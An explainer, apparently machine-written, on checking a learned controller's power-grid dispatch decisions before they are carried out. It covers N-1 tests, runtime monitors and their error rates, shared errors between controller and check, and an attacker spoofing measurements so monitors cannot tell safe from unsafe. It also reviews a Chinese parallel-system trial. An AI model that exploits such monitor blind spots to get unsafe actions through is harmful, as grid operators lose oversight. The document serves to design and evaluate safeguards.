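# Checking a learned controller's dispatch decisions before they reach the grid

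## What a dispatch decision is and how it can be checked

A dispatch decision is an instruction that changes how a network runs. On a power grid it may raise one generator's output, lower another's, or take a transmission line out of service. People in control rooms make most of these decisions, with help from computer models. Grid companies and researchers are now also testing learned controllers, which are programs that learn a rule for choosing actions from data or simulations, where an engineer would once have written it by hand.

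A learned controller can perform well for months and then choose a dangerous action in a situation that its training barely covered. Reading its millions of parameters will not reveal which situation that is. One safeguard is a check, a separate procedure that tests each proposed action against a simulation, operating knowledge or a computed safe limit, and accepts or rejects the action before it reaches the grid.

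### The control room

No one can send a generator's output to a particular customer, because the physics of the network determines how power spreads through it. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains that when a line goes out of service, the power it carried moves to the remaining lines and may overload them. An overloaded line heats up and sags towards the ground, so operators must keep every line within its thermal limit. They must also keep voltages in a safe range and generation equal to consumption.

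Checking a dispatch decision starts with measurements of the grid. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes American control rooms that receive thousands of readings from the field every few seconds. Some readings are missing or wrong, so a program called a state estimator uses all of them together to compute the network's most likely current condition. A power-flow calculation then uses that estimate to find the voltage at each node and the flow on each line. The full version solves nonlinear equations by repeated approximation. A faster version, the DC approximation, leaves out reactive power (the part of the flow that sustains voltage but delivers no energy), so it cannot detect voltage problems.

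The result for each line is its load ratio ρ, which is the flow on the line divided by the line's limit. A line is overloaded when ρ is above 1.

Operators have two main ways to lower ρ. Redispatch changes generator outputs to shift flows, which costs money because it moves the system away from the cheapest schedule. A topology action reroutes power at almost no cost, either by switching lines or by regrouping connections on the busbars, the conductors inside a substation to which lines and generators attach. Anderson and colleagues report that operators try topology actions first, then redispatch, and cut off customers only in an emergency.

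A dispatch decision must keep the grid within its limits after a failure as well as now. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) defines the (N-1) criterion as the rule that, after a contingency such as the loss of a line, the elements still in operation can handle the new situation without breaking a security limit. Operators test this in simulation by removing one element at a time, recomputing the flows and looking for violations. The European Commission requires a run at least every 15 minutes. North American standards require an assessment every 30 minutes, though most utilities make one every five, and Anderson and colleagues note that a single run for the western interconnection of the United States may cover more than 9,000 contingencies.

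### Two lines and 160 megawatts

Suppose two identical lines run side by side from a power station to a city. Each has a limit of 100 MW. Together they carry 160 MW, so each carries 80 MW and ρ is 0.8 on both.

Suppose the controller proposes to switch off one line. The check recomputes the flows, finds that the remaining line would carry all 160 MW, giving ρ = 1.6, and rejects the action because it would cause an overload. If the controller instead proposes to leave both lines on, a check that looks only at present flows finds ρ = 0.8 on each line and accepts. An N-1 test, which recomputes the flows with each line removed in turn, rejects the same proposal because an accidental loss of either line would raise ρ to 1.6 on the other.

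To pass the strict test, the operator has to get the total down to 100 MW by moving 60 MW of generation to the city's side of the lines. That costs money every hour, even if the accident never happens. European law is somewhat less strict. It allows a temporary overload after a contingency if the operator has a remedial action ready and can complete it within the time the equipment can withstand the overload. If the surviving line can carry 160 MW for some minutes and the generators can shift 60 MW within those minutes, leaving both lines on may be lawful. A check that applies this rule must simulate the remedy as well as the accident.

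Real networks offer power more than two routes. Engineers often estimate the effect of an outage with a distribution factor *d*, the share of the lost line's flow that lands on the line in question:

flow after the outage = flow before + *d* × flow on the lost line

In the two-line example, *d* is 1. Anderson and colleagues give a similar example from a synthetic grid, where two parallel lines each run near 70% of their limit and a third is out of service. An operator adding the loadings in her head gets 140%, a 40% overload. The computed overload is 34.8%, which would correspond to a *d* of about 0.93, with the rest of the power presumably finding other paths. The mental estimate is good enough to raise the alarm but would be a poor basis for deciding how many megawatts to redispatch.

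The computed answer also has limits, which Anderson and colleagues say users often neglect. Standard contingency analysis compares the network before and after an outage and assumes that the transition is stable. In practice, the loss of a large generator can set off swings that trip more equipment. The analysis also does not usually remove the equipment that would trip next, so it can miss a cascade.

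### Training by reward

Most of the learned controllers in this field come from reinforcement learning. At each step the program observes the state of the network, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that the designers have defined. Training adjusts the program so as to raise its expected discounted return, the average over many runs of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In Grid2Op, the simulator that the French transmission operator RTE provides for its research competitions, a step lasts five minutes, and a run ends in failure when any generator or consumer loses its connection.

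Training to maximize average reward can favor a controller that occasionally causes a blackout. In an invented example that ignores the discount, one controller earns a reward of 1 at every step but causes a blackout once in a million steps, with a penalty of 10,000. Its average reward is 0.99. A second controller operates more cautiously and never causes a blackout, but earns only 0.98 per step. Training would therefore favor the first, although at five minutes a step it blacks out the grid about once every nine and a half years. A larger penalty would reverse the ranking if blackouts occurred often enough in the simulation to affect training.

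Limits on averages have the same weakness. A line that runs at ρ = 0.5 for nine hours and at 1.5 for one hour has a mean of 0.6. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that most limits on a power system must hold at every instant, and that penalties in the reward encourage a controller to respect them but don't guarantee that it will. Some other methods guarantee this by correcting or blocking the action itself, but a mismatch between the simulation and the real network can break the guarantee once the controller is in service.

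One agent in the survey by van der Sar and colleagues ran a small 14-node test grid successfully in 96.5% of week-long scenarios. That is a good result for a research system using a simple method, but it means the agent failed in about one week out of 29, or nearly two a year if the scenarios were typical weeks. The competition simulator's basic rules are also easier than an operator's because they do not require the grid to be ready for the next outage, though some editions added an opponent that attacks lines.

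### Propose, check, fall back

Commonly, the controller proposes an action, and the check predicts what the action would do or compares it with rules, past cases or a precomputed limit. The check then accepts or rejects the action. If it rejects the action, the fallback may be to take no action, correct the proposal, use a simpler controller or let a human decide. A check that supplies the substitute action itself is usually called a shield.

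Control rooms already work in roughly this way without any learned component. In the workflow that Anderson and colleagues describe, an operator formulates a remedy, tests it against the current state of the system and against other contingencies, and then submits it to the reliability coordinator, the body responsible for the wider region. A learned controller would take over formulating the remedy.

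Aviation engineers have used a related design, called runtime assurance, to let untrusted software control a machine. A monitor watches the state of the system and switches control to a trusted fallback when that state nears the edge of the safe region. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), writing about mobile phone networks, explains that engineers never have to verify the learned controller, only the fallback and the condition for switching to it, which are both small and deterministic. The design works best where the danger is easy to specify. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in a study of runway detection from camera images, where a rule for what a safe image looks like is very hard to write. Such a rule is easier to write for a grid, because a line's flow and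 its limit are both numbers.

The fallback needs checking as much as the proposal does. In the two-line example, doing nothing fails the N-1 test. If a line is already overloaded, rejecting a flawed remedy and doing nothing leaves the overload in place. The winner of RTE's 2021 competition had several fallbacks. When a single topology action could not solve the problem, the program tried a sequence of them, then redispatch, then, if failure was imminent, disconnecting lines. It raised an alarm for the human operator when it could not remove the overload. The organisers gave alarms a limited attention budget so that agents would not raise them constantly.

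### Counting a check's mistakes

A check can accept an unsafe action, which is a false acceptance, or block a safe one, which is a false rejection. Coverage is the share of unsafe actions that the check catches, but the term also refers to the range of dangers it tests for. For example, a check that catches every action that would cause an overload may not test for voltage collapse.

In this invented example, a controller makes 10,000 proposals, of which 1% are unsafe. The check catches 95% of the unsafe ones and wrongly blocks 2% of the safe ones.

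| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe actions | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Five unsafe actions reach the grid, compared with 100 without the check. Of the 293 rejections, 95 are right, or about a third. The share is this low despite the check's low error rates because safe actions are 99 times as common as unsafe ones, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrong rejections. The share falls further as the controller improves. If only 0.1% of proposals were unsafe, the same check would make about 209 rejections and be right in fewer than 5% of them. An operator who has to review each rejection would soon start overriding them without looking closely, and the check's nominal coverage would then be a poor guide to how many unsafe actions it keeps off the grid.

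With one proposal every five minutes, 10,000 proposals take about five weeks. The operator would see eight or nine rejections a day, and one unsafe action would pass the check each week.

Designers can trade one error for the other by moving a threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), which concerns language models, defines false-alarm risk as the probability of flagging a safe sequence and shows that this risk never falls as the threshold becomes stricter. However, choosing a threshold on test data does not guarantee the same error rate in service. *RESCUE* (2026) reports that in experiments on robot controllers, a monitor set for 5% false alarms produced 26.5%.

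Blocking a safe action loses whatever that action would have been worth and adds the cost of the fallback that replaces it. On a grid the loss is mostly money, as with the 60 MW of redispatch, but blocking a remedy can also make the grid less secure. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures that fit the table well: safety gain (the hazard the monitor removes), residual hazard (what remains) and availability cost (the useful operation lost). These would be 95, 5 and 198 if every unsafe action did equal harm, but harm varies, and a count that gives a brief overload the same weight as a regional blackout will mislead. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes a better method, which is to replay the same scenarios with and without the monitor and compare the failures it prevented with its unnecessary interventions.

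A correct verdict is useless if it arrives too late to act on, and a thorough check takes longer than a crude one. American operators must clear violations of the most serious class of limit within 15 minutes, which leaves time for many simulations, but a voltage controller that acts every few seconds leaves far less. The *RESCUE* experiments tested monitors that watch behaviour already under way. In more than half of the episodes where the comparison could be made, every monitor raised its alarm after recovery had become impossible, though recovery had often become impossible early in the episode. A check on a proposed action runs before the action is taken, but the state of the grid keeps changing while the check runs.

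### Shared errors

A check may miss some kinds of unsafe action more often than others, although the arithmetic above applies the 5% miss rate equally to all of them. Suppose (again with invented figures) that 40 of the 100 unsafe proposals arise because the controller trained in a simulator that sets a line's limit at 100 MW, when the real limit is 90 MW. If the check uses the same simulator, it accepts all 40. It still catches 57 of the other 60 (95%), so 43 unsafe actions reach the grid instead of five, and true coverage is 57%. Anyone who measures the check's coverage inside that simulator will still get 95%, because the simulator counts the 40 as safe.

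Independence matters because a check that shares a model, data or training source with the controller can also share the controller's errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that an action is safe. Many of the competition agents simulate their own candidate actions and keep the best one. This improves their scores and filters out many blunders, but it isn't an independent check because it relies on the controller's own model.

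If the check is also a trained network, it can share another source of error with the controller. If both were trained on last year's grid layout, both would be out of date. Anderson and colleagues observed in 2024 that few if any machine-learning tools for contingency analysis had reached utility control rooms, because grid layouts keep changing and valid training data are hard to produce. Hand-written checks can also become outdated. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists this as one of the weak points of monitor designs, since sensors degrade and the operating environment changes.

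Measurements are the hardest thing to separate. If two different models use the same faulty state estimate, both will base their judgments on the wrong network state. Al-Eryani proves that an adversary who controls enough measurement channels can make a safe and an unsafe course of events produce identical readings, so that no monitor relying on those channels can tell them apart, however good its model or fast its computer. The problem is milder without an attacker, but *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) points out that even an ideal monitor can misjudge the risk, because it has only observations of the system to work from.

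The check can't be completely independent of the controller, because both have to describe the same grid. But designers can give the check something the controller lacked: separate sensors, a more detailed physical model, the written rules and past cases of experienced operators, or a parallel system, in which a simulated grid runs alongside the real one and exchanges results with it. The reliability coordinator's review of an operator's plan is valuable for the same reason. The coordinator sees the whole region, including the neighbouring networks that the operator's screens show only in part.

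## The parallel-system proposal and its trial in corrective control

Control-room operators have long simulated a remedy before carrying it out. In 2022 a Chinese group proposed that a learned controller be allowed to act on a large grid only after a simulation and a test against operators' experience. The group consisted of Fei-Yue Wang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Jianbo Guo of the State Grid Corporation of China, Guangquan Bu of the China Electric Power Research Institute and Jun Jason Zhang of Wuhan University. The proposal is based on a method Wang published in 2004 for managing systems too complicated to experiment on directly.

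### The 2004 method and its path to the grid

*Parallel Control* (Wang, 2013) divides the method into three steps, whose initials give it the name ACP. The first is to build an artificial system, a computer model of the real system that includes its operators as well as its equipment. The second is to run computational experiments on the model to see what a decision might lead to. The third is parallel execution, in which the real and artificial systems run side by side and exchange results. "Parallel" refers to this pairing, not to parallel computing, in which a computer works on parts of one problem at the same time.

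Wang had in mind systems that nobody can properly experiment on. A trial might cost too much, break the law or endanger people, and conditions might change so much afterwards that no one could repeat it. Most of this applies to a power grid, where an operator can't cause a blackout to find out whether a switching sequence is safe.

An artificial system can serve in three modes, which require different degrees of connection to the real system. For training staff, it may differ considerably from the real system and need not run at the same time. For evaluating plans, it must exchange some data with the real system. For control, the two must interact in real time. Checking live dispatch decisions requires the control mode, the most demanding of the three, because each simulation has to start from the grid's current state.

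Engineers normally adjust a model until it resembles the real system, but Wang wants the real system to move towards the artificial one. This makes sense for road traffic, where planners might model a city with the traffic flows they want and then steer real drivers towards them. It would be a mistake in a safety check. If the model puts a line's flow at 80 MW and an accurate meter reads 95 MW, the model has to change. Wang allows for this by saying that the artificial system should depend more closely on the real one where the real one is simple and physical. A grid is somewhere in between, because equations describe its power flows well but nothing comparable describes its operators.

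The early applications were mostly for managing people. At a petrochemical plant in Maoming, Wang's team built an artificial ethylene works to test management rules, train new employees and score each worker's shifts. He credits the system with more than 100 million yuan of extra profit in a year. A traffic version helped run taxis and rapid-transit buses in Guangzhou in 2010. Neither system checked the individual actions of a learned controller. Wang wrote in 2013 that the method was at an early stage and that its effectiveness needed deeper testing.

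*Artificial power system based on ACP approach* applied the method to power systems. It argued that conventional grid simulators give operators too little guidance because they model the physics but leave out human and social factors. In *Parallel dispatch*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) then proposed a whole dispatch system based on this method. They claimed that running a modern grid in real time was becoming too difficult for humans, and they expected the new system to recommend strategies to operators. They still wanted to keep what operators knew. A news item about the paper, IEEE/CAA Journal of Automatica Sinica's *Looking into the past to find the solution for managing future demand* (2019), said that human operators' wisdom and experience had a key role in coping with growing demand.

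### What the 2022 proposal requires

By 2022 the group had its own learned controllers to check. *Mutually trustworthy human-machine knowledge automation and hybrid augmented intelligence* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes a study on a simulated grid with 36 buses, or nodes. More than 60,000 actions were available at each five-minute step, most of them busbar switchings. A tree search screened 1,500 of these, and four cooperating agents each managed one part of the range of actions. The agents took 35 milliseconds on average to decide. They removed overloads quickly in most scenarios, though the paper gives no success rate. Wang and colleagues concede that the agents may not be very effective in extreme conditions, or on a future grid with a very high share of renewable generation.

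Their remedy is to combine the agents with human knowledge. People and machines divide the work according to what each does well, follow common rules with assigned responsibilities, and can interpret each other's reasoning. The decisions are also verified. Wang and colleagues call verification by parallel systems and knowledge engineering "a feasible and practical pathway for real-world applications".

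Verification can compare a decision with knowledge from past cases and experience, or test it in many virtual scenarios. Wang and colleagues cite the 2004 method for the second approach. Human supervisors then use interpretability tools to judge whether the machine is correct and reliable, and they keep monitoring and adjusting it while it is in service.

Four supporting techniques have to be in place first:

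- an empirical knowledge architecture, which holds operating rules, past cases and operators' experience in a form that a program can test actions against;
- a computing architecture for the parallel systems, which has to run virtual scenarios fast enough to be of use;
- automatic data generators that use deep reinforcement learning;
- networks of semantic knowledge, which represent how people, machines and materials in the system relate to one another.

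The paper names these techniques but does not say which past cases count, how far ahead the simulation runs or which limits it tests, so a utility could not build the check from this description. The third technique is the least self-explanatory, but it is probably meant to supply situations that operating records lack. *Framework and Key Technologies of Human-machine Hybrid-augmented Intelligence System* (Fan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which describes a related design and also has Jianbo Guo as an author, explains that a large grid spends nearly all its time close to a few typical conditions. Its records therefore contain plenty of normal operation and very few faults.

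### From proposal to action

The group worked out the idea in detail for corrective control, which removes an overload that has already appeared. The procedure at each step is as follows.

1. The system collects information on the state of the grid, which the agent receives as its observation.
2. The system decides whether the grid is in an emergency, judging by which lines have tripped and how long overloads have lasted. In an emergency the dispatcher acts at once on his or her own experience.
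3. If there is no emergency, the agent proposes an action.
4. The proposal must agree with prior rules and experience. If it does not, the dispatcher decides what to do.
5. The proposal must then pass a test in simulation software. If it fails, the dispatcher again decides.
6. An action that passes both tests goes to the grid.

Requiring an action to pass both tests reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Suppose, with invented figures, that the experience test accepts 10% of unsafe actions and the simulation accepts 5%. If their errors are unrelated, only 0.5% of unsafe actions pass both. If every unsafe action that passes the simulation also passes the experience test, 5% pass both, and the experience test adds no protection. Now suppose that the tests wrongly block 5% and 2% of safe actions. If these errors are unrelated, the pair blocks 6.9% of safe actions (1 − 0.95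 × 0.98), all of which go to the dispatcher. The benefit of a second test therefore depends heavily on how much its errors differ from those of the first, but most of the extra rejections occur regardless.

The emergency rule removes the learned controller from the decision when its speed would be most valuable. Wang and colleagues justify this by the need for timely and effective action, and their doubts about the agents in extreme conditions also support the rule. However, they also argue at length that human attention and reaction times are too limited for a modern grid. The procedure leaves the dispatcher with the most urgent cases and every case where the agent's proposal fails a test. A dispatcher who has spent weeks watching the agent handle routine overloads may have less recent practice when one of these cases arises.

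The choice of emergency threshold is therefore important, but the paper gives no number for it. With a low threshold the agent seldom acts, while a high one leaves it in control when several lines are already in trouble.

The procedure also does not test the dispatcher's own actions. Once the decision passes to a person, that person's choice goes straight to the grid, even when there is no emergency and a simulation would be feasible. This seems inconsistent with the paper's title, which refers to mutual trust, and with its statement that people and machines must each be able to trust the other's decisions. The American operators whom Anderson and colleagues describe do simulate their own remedies.

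The paper also gives two accounts of how much authority the agent should have. In its general description, the system sits on top of the existing dispatch system and offers suggestions. In abnormal conditions it verifies countermeasures automatically, and a human operator makes the final decision. In the corrective-control procedure, an action that passes both tests is carried out without human approval. The checks matter far more in this procedure because no operator reviews an action they wrongly accept.

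### The trial on a 62-bus region

The trial used a model of a 62-bus region of a 300-bus Chinese grid. One part of the region, the sending end, exports power to the other, the receiving end, over two corridors of alternating-current lines. Dispatchers knew from experience that the line between buses 27 and 31, in the sending end, was prone to exceed its thermal limit, so the group designated it the critical line. An overload there or elsewhere could trip a line and start a cascade.

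Dispatchers can respond by switching lines or by redispatching generators, and there are many combinations to consider. The sending end has 14 generators and the receiving end 20. With at most three generators adjusted in one action, Wang and colleagues put the number of candidate actions at 4,760. They show no working, but the figure matches a count of all sets of two or three generators that include at least one at each end:

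- one generator from each end: 14 × 20 = 280
- two from the sending end and one from the receiving end: 91 × 20 = 1,820
- one from the sending end and two from the receiving end: 14 × 190 = 2,660

These add up to 4,760. Restricting the sets to those that span both ends makes physical sense because lowering output at one end and raising it at the other changes the flow through the corridors while keeping total generation the same. If this is the count they used, it covers only the choice of generators. Deciding how many megawatts to raise or lower each one multiplies the possibilities, and line switching adds more.

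The number of possible sets helps explain why a learned controller would be used to make the proposal. If one power-flow calculation took 50 milliseconds (an invented figure), trying each of the 4,760 sets once would take about four minutes of a five-minute step. Running an N-1 test with 100 contingencies on every set would take more than six hours on the same computer, while testing one proposal would take about five seconds. An agent that quickly proposes a single candidate therefore leaves time for a thorough check, provided its proposals are usually worth checking.

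Wang and colleagues trained their agent in power-grid simulation software and gave it data on how operators switch transmission lines. They then compared two ways of running the grid in what they call a typical scenario.

| | Early overload on line 27–31 | Later overload on another key line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | The agent changes the grid's topology and quickly removes the overload | The agent finds no effective action | The system collapses |
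| Agent, tests and dispatcher | The agent's topology action fails the experience test; the dispatcher redispatches generators and removes the overload | The agent's action passes both tests and removes the overload | The grid keeps running |

The published plot shows the highest load ratio on the grid over roughly 18 five-minute steps, or an hour and a half. Its scale runs from 0.97 to 1.03, so the overloads it shows are at most about 3%. The dispatcher's redispatch raised one generator's output and lowered another's. The paper does not give the number of megawatts or the cost, which would have been useful for comparison because the agent's switching would have cost almost nothing.

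### How far the result supports the check

Wang and colleagues infer from the trial that the AI and the dispatcher can complement each other if they cooperate in a reasonable way. The trial is consistent with that, but it is a single example. A method that works only 5% of the time would still succeed in a single attempt one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that a procedure fails in fewer than 1% of scenarios, the group would need about 300 independent scenarios without a failure. They also do not report how many unsafe actions the check caught or missed, or how many safe actions it blocked, so its coverage cannot be estimated. Nor do they report how long the check took. The 35 milliseconds from the 36-bus study is the time those agents took to choose an action.

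A more basic gap is that the dispatcher never runs the grid alone. The trial compares the agent alone with the agent assisted by a dispatcher and two tests. If the dispatcher alone would have handled both overloads, the comparison shows the value of having a dispatcher, which nobody disputed. The paper does not identify the dispatcher or report whether that person knew how the agent-only run had ended.

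According to the table, the early rescue was due entirely to the experience test and the dispatcher. The procedure runs the experience test first, so a proposal that fails it never reaches the simulation. As far as the account shows, the simulation test was applied only to the later action, which it accepted. The trial therefore includes no case of the simulated grid stopping a bad decision, although the simulation test was half of the proposed check and the half most closely tied to the parallel-system idea.

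The simulation might well have let the early action through. In the agent-only run, the switching removed the overload on line 27–31, as intended. A simulation covering only the next few minutes would have shown lower flow on the critical line, and the action would have passed unless it broke another limit. To block the action, the simulation would have had to extend to the later overload or include an N-1 test showing that the switched grid had lost its margin.

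It is also uncertain whether the early switching was a mistake. The two runs diverged at that point and later met a second overload in different network conditions. The agent handled the overload in one run but not in the other. The switching may have weakened the grid, as the experience test would suggest. Or it may have been harmless but led to a state the agent handles badly, which a different harmless action might have avoided by luck. More runs could separate these explanations: one with the simulation test alone, one with the experience test alone, and one in which the dispatcher did not intervene until the second overload. Repeating them from many starting points would also show how often the experience test blocks harmless topology actions.

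Both tests also rely on simulation software, as the agent's training did. Wang and colleagues do not say whether the tests and the training used different programs or data. If they used the same ones, a fresh calculation could still expose the agent's bad response to an unfamiliar condition, but not a mistake in the shared model. The trial could not have revealed such a mistake in any case, because the grid the agent controlled was also simulated.

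The overlap in experience is harder to judge. The agent had trained on operators' switching decisions, yet it proposed a switching action that the experience test rejected. The test must therefore have contained something the agent had not learned, which is mild evidence that the two did not fully overlap. It might have been a rule about when redispatch is preferable, but the paper does not identify the rule or case that led to the rejection. Operators' experience also has limits. They had singled out line 27–31 as the one to watch, but the agent-only run ended in collapse after a different line overloaded.

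The framework by Fan and colleagues uses the same digital twin for both training and checking. The twin is a detailed simulation of the grid, fed with historical and real-time operating data. It checks calculations about the grid, generates the abnormal situations that the AI system needs for training, and serves as the virtual environment in which the AI learns its control strategies. Sharing a twin is economical, since a good one is expensive to build and every part of the system benefits from improvements to it. But any error in the twin would then affect both the controller and its check.

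Fan and colleagues separate the systems for a different purpose, cybersecurity. The twin and the AI system sit in a management network, and isolation devices separate it from the production network that issues commands. Trained models and knowledge pass to the production network as copies, and the twin never controls the grid directly. This protects against an intruder or a corrupted file, but not against a modelling mistake, which would be copied across too.

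### Scoring an agent before it goes to work

A parallel system can also assess the controller as a whole before anyone puts it in charge. *Parallel System Based Quantitative Assessment and Self-evolution for Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for this called PLASE. Fei-Yue Wang and Jun Jason Zhang are among the authors. PLASE trains an agent for corrective control in an artificial grid, scores it, changes its settings and retrains it, looking for the highest-scoring version.

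A score summarises an agent's performance over many situations, so it is of limited use for checking a single action in the current one. An agent's good score last month gives a dispatcher little evidence that the line switching it proposes at 14:05 will not overload a neighbouring line. Scoring is useful earlier, for keeping weak agents out of the control room.

In principle the artificial grid should behave like the real one. The paper expresses this as a minimisation of

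D(Yᴿ₁:ₜ, Yᴬ₁:ₜ)

where Yᴿ₁:ₜ is the series of observations from the real grid up to time t, Yᴬ₁:ₜ is the corresponding series from the artificial grid, and D is the distance between the two. The designers can reduce D by adjusting the rule by which the artificial grid moves from one state to the next, the rule that turns its state into observations, and the actions taken in both grids. Because actions on the real grid are among the things to adjust, the formula accommodates Wang's idea of steering the real system towards the artificial one as well as the more usual practice of correcting the model.

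Zhang and colleagues do not go on to use the formula. They treat the two rules as known and write that the distance D "could be ignored". Their experiment has no real grid from which to measure it. The target is a 36-bus system, extracted from a standard 118-bus test network and simulated in Grid2Op, with 59 lines, 22 generators and about 70,000 possible actions. For a check on a working grid, D would be one of the most useful measurements. A sudden rise in it would be a sign that the simulator no longer matched the network and that operators should stop relying on its results.

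Training and scoring use different yardsticks. During training, each line with load ratio ρ contributes

max(0, 1 − ρ²) − 10 max(0, ρ − 1) − 5 max(0, ρ − 0.9)

to the reward at each step, and the program divides the total over all lines by 100. A line at ρ = 0.8 contributes 0.36 before the division, a line at 0.95 contributes −0.15, and a line at 1.05 contributes −1.25. The penalty thus begins before the line reaches its limit and steepens once it is over. If the whole system fails, the reward for that step is −2. With all 59 lines at half load, the agent earns 0.44 per step, so the penalty for a blackout equals four or five quiet steps. The loss of all later reward in that run adds to the deterrent.

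To score the agent, Zhang and colleagues drew on human intelligence testing to define 35 indexes of machine intelligence, including accuracy, emergency response and emotion perception. They used one, the "transferring index", which is meant to measure how well the agent handles new scenarios. They calculated it from the operating cost in 24 week-long test scenarios absent from the training data. Each scenario's cost includes energy losses and redispatch costs while the grid runs, plus a blackout cost for the rest of the week if the grid collapses. A lower cost gives a higher score.

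Had they used several measures, an entropy method would have set the weights. For measure n it takes each item's share rₘₙ of the total over M items and computes

eₙ = −(1 / ln M) Σₘ rₘₙ ln rₘₙ

The weight of the measure is then proportional to 1 − eₙ. If two items share a total equally, eₙ is 1 and the weight is zero. If they split it 90 to 10, eₙ is about 0.47 and the weight is positive. The method therefore gives more weight to measures that vary more between items, regardless of their importance. This is a risk in a safety assessment, because a measure of emergency response would drop out of the score if it were equal for every item. The experiment used only one measure, which had a weight of 1, so it did not test the weighting method.

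To choose the next settings to try, PLASE uses Bayesian optimisation, a technique for problems in which each trial is expensive. Here one trial means training an agent for up to about a million steps. A statistical model, the Gaussian process, uses the scores so far to predict the score of any untried combination of settings, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The program rates each combination by its expected improvement on the best score so far, I*:

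(μ − I*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (μ − I*) / σ

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal curve. Suppose the best score is 31.7. A combination with a predicted score of 31 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has almost no expected improvement, because it is very unlikely to beat 31.7. One with a predicted score of only 30 but a standard deviation of 3 has an expected improvement of about 0.53, so the program would try that one. After each trial it updates the model with the new score.

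The training settings and network size made a large difference. The baseline agent, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a batch size of 64 and a network layer of 128 units, reached an average final score of 31.717 over ten training runs. The score fell to 17.810 with a layer of 16 units and to 18.943 with 256. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the score was 20.060 and training stopped early. A utility that changed one of these numbers could end up with a much worse controller, which is a good reason to score every new version before use.

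The evidence that PLASE improves on a competent starting point is weaker. Its best agent, which differs from the baseline only in its batch size of 8, scored 32.830 on average, 3.5% more than the baseline. Zhang and colleagues describe this score as an increase of about 88% over the "original agent", which they do not define. The percentage implies that the original agent scored about 17.5.

Even that gain may be partly due to chance. The optimiser's five settings were the same ones that had given the best result in an earlier experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues varied the batch size by hand. The average final score in that experiment was 32.063, so two sets of runs with identical settings differed by 0.77 points, more than two thirds of the 1.11 points that separate the best agent from the baseline.

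PLASE also used the same 24 test scenarios to choose the winning settings and to report the winner's score, which tends to make the chosen agent look slightly better than it is. A fresh set of scenarios would give a fairer figure, and the number that ended in a blackout would be more useful to a grid operator than an average score that counts a blackout only as a cost. New scenarios from the same simulator would still contain any errors in its model of the grid.

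PLASE ranks agents but sets no passing threshold. In Fan and colleagues' framework, the system evaluates the model's results on each task and passes them on only if they exceed a threshold. Otherwise, it retrains the model if there is time and hands the task to a human if there isn't.

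## Checking proposed actions against dispatch rules and recorded experience

A power-flow calculation can show that reconnecting a line would relieve an overload, but it doesn't account for a repair crew still working on the line. Dispatchers avoid such mistakes by following written procedures and remembering what went wrong before. An automatic check can use that knowledge only after someone puts it into a form that a program can compare with a proposed action. The experience test in the 2022 trial was such a check, although its designers did not identify which rule or case blocked the agent's switching.

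The knowledge is spread across several kinds of documents. Regulations set limits and required procedures. Switching orders, known in China as operation tickets, list the steps for taking equipment out of service or putting it back. Fault records describe what failed, what the operators did and what happened as a result.

### From regulation to verdict

Suppose a utility's regulations contain this rule: "The dispatcher may return a line to service after work only when every work party has reported clear and removed its portable earths." Portable earths are cables that a crew clamps between a dead line and the ground. If someone energises the line by mistake, the cables give the current a safer path than the crew's bodies.

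A programmer, or a language model whose output a dispatcher reviews, turns the sentence into a condition and a verdict:

The checker rejects any action that would energise a line with a work permit unless every party on the permit has both reported clear and removed its earths.

The two identical lines in the earlier example each have a limit of 100 MW. Line B is out of service for repair and line A carries 110 MW, so line A's load ratio ρ is 1.1. At 14:05 the controller proposes to reconnect line B. A power-flow calculation shows that each line would then carry 55 MW, so a check based only on that calculation would accept the action. The rule test looks up the permit for line B.

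| Work party | Reported clear | Portable earths | Condition met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 13:40 | Removed | Yes |
| Party 2 | No entry | Removed | No |

The check rejects the action. The fallback is to move at least 10 MW of generation to the city's side of the lines, which costs money but endangers no one.

The blank entry shows how easily a regulation can be mistranslated into a program. A program that reads a missing entry as "no work in progress" would accept the action and energise a line that people may be touching. The regulation requires a positive report, so the program has to treat missing data as a failed condition.

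The verdict also depends on the permit log being accurate and up to date. If party 2 left at 14:00 but a clerk records it at 14:20, the check blocks a safe remedy for 15 minutes. If the clerk mistakenly records another crew's report against line B, the check accepts an action that could kill someone.

### Rules, graphs and past cases

If-then rules suit requirements that are either met or not met. *Real-time power system dispatch scheme using grid expert strategy-based imitation learning* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives two such rules for generators. A generator may shut down only when its output is at or below its minimum, and it may start again only after it has been off for a set time. A power-flow calculation would miss a breach of the second rule, because the flows are the same whether the generator has been off for ten minutes or ten hours.

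A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as "breaker 12 – connects – line B" and "line B – has permit – 407". Starting from the equipment named in a proposed action, a program can follow the links to the permits and rules that concern it. Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Model-Driven Task Generation and Multidimensional Verification for Power Grid Operation*, use four types of entity: equipment, measurements, topology and operations. They also train a vector for each entity and each relation so that, for a true fact,

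first entity + relation ≈ second entity

This lets a program infer links that nobody recorded. An inferred link could help identify a rule to consult, but it would be a poor reason to accept an action. For example, a line should not be energised just because its vector resembles those of lines with no crews working on them.

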